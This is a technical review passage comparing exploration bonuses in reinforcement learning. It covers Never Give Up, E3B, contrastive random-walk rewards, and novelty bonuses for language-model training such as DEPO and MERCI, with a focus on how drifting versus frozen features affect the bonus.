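The other drawback is that the agent loses its record of earlier episodes. *Never Give Up* restores some of it by multiplying the episodic bonus by a factor between 1 and 5 based on RND's prediction error. Because RND's target network is frozen, this longer record doesn't depend on the changing encoder. Predictor forgetting could still inflate the factor, but never above 5. Removing the factor lowered the full agent's average score on Montezuma's Revenge from 10,400 to 3,000. On Pitfall!, a simpler version of the agent did better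 without it, scoring 15,200 instead of 9,400, although those averages come from three runs with widely varying scores.

### When random features fail

One experiment in *Never Give Up* had the opposite outcome to the encoder comparison by Seo and colleagues. The agent explored randomly generated mazes in which every wall piece changed colour at each step. It learned to follow each branch as far as possible and then backtrack when it used inverse-dynamics features, but with fixed random features it learned only to avoid hitting the walls, which would end the episode. With the random features, it could collect rewards by moving back and forth between two positions, because the changing colours kept producing new features.

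The random features never changed, so the problem was what they encoded. The standard robot-control tasks had no such distraction, but Seo and colleagues also examined robot images with changing background colours. They found that averaging the features of several random encoders helped identify images with similar body positions. They did not test averaging in a maze.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader comparison of four bonuses, alone and in combination, on 16 tasks in grid worlds and computer-generated games. The best reward for each task included the *Never Give Up* bonus 12 times, RE3 ten times, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module nine times and E3B six times. These counts are weak evidence about whether frozen or learned features are better. Each bonus appeared in about 60% of the candidate rewards, so choosing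 winners at random would include each one about ten times. RE3, which has a frozen encoder, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which has a learning encoder, were both close to that number.

### E3B's summary of the episode

*Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (E3B) replaces the list of remembered vectors with a matrix C, which starts as λI and gains φφᵀ for each state the agent visits. The bonus is φᵀC⁻¹φ.

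Suppose λ is 0.1, the value the researchers used for the dungeon tasks in MiniHack, and the agent has visited a corridor with features (1, 0) nine times in this episode. C then has 9.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bonus is 1/9.1, or about 0.11, for a tenth visit to the corridor and 1/0.1, or 10, for a first visit to a room with features (0, 1). If every state had its own feature in this way, the bonus would be close to one divided by the number of visits.

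Suppose an encoder update mid-episode rotates all features by 90 degrees, while C stays the same. The corridor's features become (0, 1), so the tenth visit earns 10. The room's features become (−1, 0), so the first visit earns 0.11. The program can't correct C using C alone, because it has added all the earlier vectors together. It would have to keep the observations, encode them again and rebuild the matrix.

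The published algorithm avoids this by resetting C at the start of each episode and training the encoder only after the episode ends, so all the vectors in C come from the same version of the encoder. The experiments, however, trained on 80-step segments from many parallel games, so some encoder updates may have happened during an episode.

The researchers also tested a version that never reset C, and it did significantly worse across 16 MiniHack tasks. Stale features may have contributed, because C then combined vectors from every version of the encoder. But MiniHack generates a new dungeon for each episode, so even with a fixed encoder, a lifetime memory would reduce the bonus for exploring a new dungeon that resembled earlier ones. Keeping the observations and rebuilding C from them with the current encoder would have shown how much of the drop in performance came from stale features.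 Another version used the policy network's features and also did worse, but those features differ from the encoder's in content as well as in how they change.

Resetting C also lets the agent collect the same useless rewards in every episode. In some MiniHack tasks, the full set of 78 actions includes paying a shopkeeper. When no shopkeeper is present, this action produces a message but changes nothing else. The researchers saw agents collect bonuses by triggering many such messages instead of exploring. They suspect that the encoder kept information about the messages because it helps to identify the agent's actions. They removed the irrelevant actions from these tasks for every method they compared.

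### E3B with different memory networks

A policy often needs to remember where it has been to collect an episodic bonus. In August 2026, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tested E3B with five kinds of memory network and with a policy that had no memory. The study also included NovelD, which rewards an increase in RND's error from one observation to the next, but only when the agent reaches the new observation for the first time in the episode. NovelD's features come from a frozen random network, whereas E3B's encoder keeps learning.

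In MysteryPath, the agent must find an invisible path to a visible goal, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. In MemoryS13, it must look at an object and later choose the matching one at a junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. The table shows success rates averaged over ten runs, in which the agent received a reward only for success.

| Memory network | MysteryPath, no bonus | MysteryPath, E3B | MysteryPath, NovelD | MemoryS13, no bonus | MemoryS13, E3B | MemoryS13, NovelD |
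|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| None | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

E3B did about as well as NovelD in most cases, so its changing encoder caused no obvious harm. This fits the expectation that resetting C limits the effect of drift. However, the researchers did not measure drift, and the two bonuses also differ in how they distribute rewards over an episode. In these small grid worlds, E3B comes close to counting visits to each position, and an encoder's position features may stabilize fairly early in training.

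E3B had no meaningful effect on a third task, in which the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols in reverse. The symbols appeared on a fixed schedule, so there was nothing to explore.

When the researchers added a reward for each step of progress along the path in MysteryPath, E3B lowered the success rate from 0.75 to 0.61 with RetNet and from 0.31 to 0.18 with GRU. RetNet's success rate with NovelD was 0.78. The researchers attribute the drops to E3B's bonus at every step, which they say interferes with a task reward from which the agent already learns what to remember. Drift isn't needed to explain the drops, because an episodic bonus returns in every new episode and can keep competing with the task reward even if the encoder has stopped changing.

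### A reward that restarts its encoder

Pan and colleagues identify representation drift as a problem for visit counts and use a network's loss instead. Their contrastive-random-walk reward compares states with each other within a short sequence rather than with states stored in a long-term memory.

For Montezuma's Revenge, one method cuts each frame into 16 overlapping patches and encodes each one. An imaginary walker starts at one patch, moves to a patch in the next frame, and then moves back. It is more likely to move between patches with similar features, because the probability of moving from patch i to patch j is proportional to exp(sᵢ·sⱼ/τ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the patches' features and τ is a constant. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the walker returns to its starting patch, summed over all starting patches. The intrinsic reward is this loss plus a constant.

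If each frame has two patches and the walker picks the matching patch with probability 0.88 both forward and back, it returns to its starting patch with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79, and the loss for that patch is 0.24. If the encoder can't tell the patches apart, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss on familiar sequences, so the reward for them shrinks.

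The current encoder processes both frames, so the calculation uses no stale vectors. Rotating all features together doesn't change the reward, because the products sᵢ·sⱼ stay the same. But training on a new room can make the encoder worse at matching patches from an old one, which would raise the old room's reward.

Pan and colleagues do not try to prevent such changes, and they deliberately make a much larger one. In their simple test environment, the reward approached zero too soon, so they reset the encoder's weights whenever the average reward fell below a threshold. Each reset can make every familiar state rewarding again.

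This worked well in MountainCar with its usual reward, which subtracts one point for every step, up to 200 steps. The average score was −110.6, compared with −118.3 for RND, −121.0 for a count-based method and −139.6 for an agent that sometimes acted at random. The researchers call the resets essential. Lowering the threshold delays them, and performance could then drop significantly.

The result suggests that false novelty can be useful when the agent would otherwise stop exploring too early. MountainCar is a favourable case, because the state is only the car's position and speed, and the agent can revisit the same states quickly. In a game with many rooms, a reset could reward the agent for returning to all the rooms near the start, even though the reward it still needs to find is much farther away.

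The test on Montezuma's Revenge lasted only 300 episodes, which was too short to show whether this happens, and the agent never left the first room. The intrinsic reward rose at first and then fell, which Pan and colleagues interpret as curiosity that faded as the agent explored. Changes in the encoder could also have caused the initial rise. A test on stored frames would have separated the two explanations.

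## Exploration bonuses computed from a language model's own features

Novelty bonuses for language models also require a choice between a lasting memory and one that the program empties regularly. A state is a prompt plus a partial or complete answer, and an action adds the next token, a word or part of a word. Designers often use the model's own hidden states, the activations of its last layer, as features. If that model is also the policy being trained, the features drift as it learns. This drift matters most if the program compares features computed at different points in training.

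### Why sampled answers become alike

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, and a program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

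This makes the model more reliable but less varied. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On the Spider test set, GRPO raised the share of problems the model solved with its most likely answer from 69.0% to 74.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.6% to 82.9%.

A novelty bonus is meant to keep the model trying alternative answers. False novelty can do less harm here than in a game because the model can't choose its next prompt, so a false bonus on an old prompt can't draw the model back to it. If the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO subtracts the group average, any error that is the same for every answer in the group also cancels. Drift then affects what the model learns only if it changes the bonus by different amounts for different answers to the same prompt.

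### Novelty within one batch

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies E3B's elliptical formula, φᵀC⁻¹φ, to whole answers. The method averages the hidden states over an answer's tokens, uses a random projection to reduce the result to 32 or 128 numbers, and subtracts the group's average. The matrix C covers only the answers to the same prompt in the current batch.

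Suppose seven of eight answers use substitution and have the features (1, 0), while the eighth uses geometry and has (0, 1). With λ = 1, the geometric answer gets a bonus of about 0.56 and each of the others gets about 0.01. These bonuses would be the same even if the model had used geometry on this prompt in a thousand earlier batches, because the program rebuilds C from scratch each time. Like an episodic bonus, this method rewards variety only within the current group.

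This calculation never compares features from different points in training. The program also draws a new random projection at every step, which would make any record carried over from earlier steps unusable. The features are also fixed, because they come from the base model, before reinforcement learning. The appendix on computing costs identifies this source, while the main text describes the features only as the model's hidden states. Running the base model as well makes each training step take about 1.37 times as long.

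Using the current policy's hidden states would save that time and still compare only features from the same version of the model. However, training could then push apart the features of similar answers and raise their bonuses without producing new ideas, much as it did in Fang, Zhao and Liu's maze agent. Tuyls and colleagues did not compare the two sources of features.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems and compared their method with GRPO and with a reward for answers to which the current policy assigns low probability. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, their model solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the GRPO model did with 256. The reward for unlikely answers did slightly better than their method on this test up to 64 attempts. They withheld their bonus when every answer in a group was wrong, because rewarding variety among wrong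 answers hurt performance.

They also used the formula to choose varied answers from a model that was no longer training, so its features could not drift. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the number of answers they had to check before finding a correct one by over 50% on four of five tasks. Weaker models gained nothing or did worse than with random selection, so the benefit depends on what the features contain.

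*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds the same kind of bonus to a method for training a model to write short fiction. A frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of stories on a growing list of criteria, and a story's main reward is its share of wins. The paper's notation suggests that the bonus uses hidden states from the policy being trained, but all the features in a batch still come from the same weights.

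The bonus lowered most scores. On FictionBench, the trained model's win rate against the starting model fell from 73.9% to 60.0%. On Creative Writing Bench, it fell from 69.3% to 48.9%, but changing only the order of the criteria gave win rates between 51.4% and 72.1%. The FictionBench drop is more convincing, because all three alternative orders gave win rates of at least 73.9% there. The score on a third benchmark, LechMazur, rose from 80.9 to 82.2.

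The scaling of the bonus might explain the losses, though a mismatch between old and new features can't. The program rescales the bonuses within each group to a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies them by 0.1. If the stories become nearly identical, rescaling magnifies the small differences that remain, so the bonus doesn't shrink. One unusual story among eight could receive a bonus about 0.30 higher than the others, which is about as much as it would gain by winning two more of its seven comparisons.

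### Records that span the whole run

A bonus computed within one batch can't distinguish an approach that is new to the model from one that is only rare in that batch. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) describes DEPO, a method that keeps a longer record. DEPO trains a model on preferences. The model writes two answers, a judge picks the better one, and training makes that answer more likely. In the experiments, the judge is another model standing in for a person.

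If ψ is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, the bonus is

γ√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), with V = λI + Σψψᵀ.

The sum covers all past comparisons, and γ sets the size of the bonus. Because V combines comparisons from the whole run, the features need to keep the same meaning throughout. The researchers take the features from a frozen copy of the starting model and keep the random projection fixed.

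Keeping the projection fixed helps prevent a repeated comparison from being scored as new. Suppose the same comparison has occurred 100 times, its feature vector has length 1, and λ is 1. The quantity under the square root is then about 0.01. If the program drew a new projection to 512 numbers each time, the latest vector would be nearly at right angles to the earlier ones, and the quantity would be about 0.9. Hidden states from a changing policy could cause the same kind of error more gradually.

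The program subtracts the average features of the answers sampled for a prompt, and that average changes as the policy changes. The subtraction doesn't affect comparisons, because both answers have the same average subtracted and it cancels when the program takes their difference.

A version of Llama-3-8B trained with DEPO for three rounds won 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following general instructions. The best of three other methods won 40.1%, and ordinary preference training without an exploration bonus won 36.1%. On grade-school maths, DEPO matched the best baseline. A separate coding model trained with DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, against 58.4% for the best baseline, but its lead on hard problems was only 0.3 points.

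It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the long record. The program adjusts γ so that a typical past comparison keeps a bonus of about 0.02. The published training objective puts this bonus inside a logistic function, where it changes an answer's weight in the update by at most about 2%. Zhang and colleagues tested larger and smaller bonuses but did not test a bonus of zero or compare frozen features with current ones.

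*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate memory of answers for each prompt. A correct answer receives a bonus of 1 minus its cosine similarity to the most similar answer in memory, and a wrong answer receives none. The features come from a separate sentence-embedding model that needs no additional training, so an exact repeat always receives zero. If the features came from the policy instead, and its hidden states had rotated by 30 degrees since the answer was stored, the repeat would receive 0.13.

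On six maths benchmarks, this novelty reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy from 47.1% with GRPO to 51.1%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 70.6%. The memory also includes the other answers in the current group, so these gains don't show that remembering older answers helps.

### Counting with coin flips

MERCI, which Zhang, Li and colleagues presented in October 2025, estimates visit counts without storing past answers in a table. Each time a state occurs, the program flips several virtual coins and records each result as +1 or −1. A coin-flipping network learns to predict the results from the state's features. As with the random numbers in Ash and colleagues' bonus, the best prediction for each coin after n visits is the average of its results, and the square of that prediction is 1/n on average.

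If one coin gives +1, +1, −1 and +1 over four visits, the average is 0.5 and its square is 1/4. Four results of +1 would give 1, so a single coin is unreliable. MERCI averages the squares over 20 coins, which would still leave a typical error of about 32% for a well-visited state even if the network learned perfectly. Similar states can share a count because the network gives similar outputs for similar features.

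The features come from a second copy of the language model, made before reinforcement learning, so updates to the policy can't change them. The policy writes an answer, the copy processes it, and a small network on the copy's last layer predicts the coin flips.

The paper is less clear about whether the copy keeps training. One passage describes updating the whole coin-flipping network, but the algorithm lists only φ, the small network's weights. The learning rate for these updates during reinforcement learning is 0.0001, a hundred times the policy's. That would be very high for retraining a model with seven billion weights, so probably only the small network trains.

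If the copy is frozen, its features don't drift, but training the small network on new answers can still cause predictor forgetting. If the copy also trains, its features change, but the prediction target doesn't, because the coin flips don't depend on an encoder. The copy would then be part of the predictor, and a false rise in the bonus for an old answer would again be due to forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues tested MERCI with GRPO and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The table shows averages over six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in 8, 16 or 256 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

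| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5% | 65.2% |
| GRPO, trained about twice as long | 41.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| GRPO with MERCI, no noise filter | 38.9% | 63.8% |
| DAPO | 42.2% | 66.9% |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9% | 69.0% |

The paper gives GRPO's average as 65.8% in the last column, but GRPO's six scores average 65.2%. On Spider, MERCI raised GRPO's result with 16 attempts from 82.9% to 85.6%, still below the model's 94.6% before training.

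The noise filter withholds the bonus from material such as irrelevant program code and meaningless repetition. Without the filter, the agent did worse than with GRPO alone. The environment is deterministic, unlike a noisy TV, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. But the policy can itself generate an almost endless supply of unusual text. The researchers tested their filters and different ways of adding up the bonus, but did not measure drift or compare frozen features with current ones.

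In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) attach a coin-flipping network directly to the policy. Their method searches a tree of partial answers and favours branches with low counts. Ordinary tree search counts each branch separately, so a familiar approach in different words looks unexplored. Their method instead uses one linear layer on the policy's hidden states to estimate a count that similar branches share.

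Training the policy changes the hidden states, although training this layer doesn't change the policy. The layer learns from accumulated pairs of hidden states and coin flips, so its training data can mix features from earlier and later versions of the policy. The design suggests that this drift could affect the layer, but the researchers don't report such a failure.

The layer's starting weights would determine whether the error makes a familiar state look newer or more familiar. Suppose an update rotates the state's features by 30 degrees towards an unseen direction, as in the example for Ash and colleagues' bonus. If the layer's outputs in that direction still have their starting squared size of 1, the estimate of 1/n again rises to about 0.25. If those outputs started near zero, the estimate falls by about a quarter, and the state looks slightly more familiar.

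On five maths benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy over standard tree search by 4.96 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.37 points for Qwen3-4B. Most of that gain, 3.79 and 2.71 points respectively, came from replacing the standard counts with the learned ones after training, when the policy no longer changed. The remaining gain of about 1.2 and 1.7 points came from using the learned counts during training, when drift could affect them.

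### Frozen features compared with current ones

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a different reason for using a frozen network. Its method adds a bonus for correct answers containing tokens to which a frozen copy of the starting model assigns low probability. The paper argues that if the current policy set these probabilities, the target would drift towards what the model already does well, and the reward for diversity would weaken.

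In this case, drift would make the bonus too small, not too large. But some weakening of the bonus is desirable. The frozen copy gives an answer the same raw score after a thousand repeats as it did the first time, so that score doesn't measure how often the model has given the answer.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) directly compares frozen and changing features, though for a reward that doesn't measure novelty. A small network learns to compute an extra reward from the hidden states of the prompt and answer, and its weights then stay fixed while Llama-3-8B-Instruct trains. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the network's output was 0.002 with hidden states from the frozen starting model and 0.087 with hidden states from the changing policy. The final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 90.8% with frozen features and 87.1% with changing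 ones.

The result supports freezing the features when the reward network can't adapt, but it is weaker evidence for novelty bonuses, whose predictors usually keep training. The variance may also include effects other than drift, since it should be exactly zero instead of 0.002 when the inputs are the same and every network is frozen.

The win rates are also unusually high. Chu reports 61.0% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any further training, while DEPO's version of Llama-3-8B reached only 41.6% after three rounds. A more relevant experiment would run the November tree-search method twice, once with the policy's hidden states and once with a frozen copy's, and compare the counts for the same stored answers.
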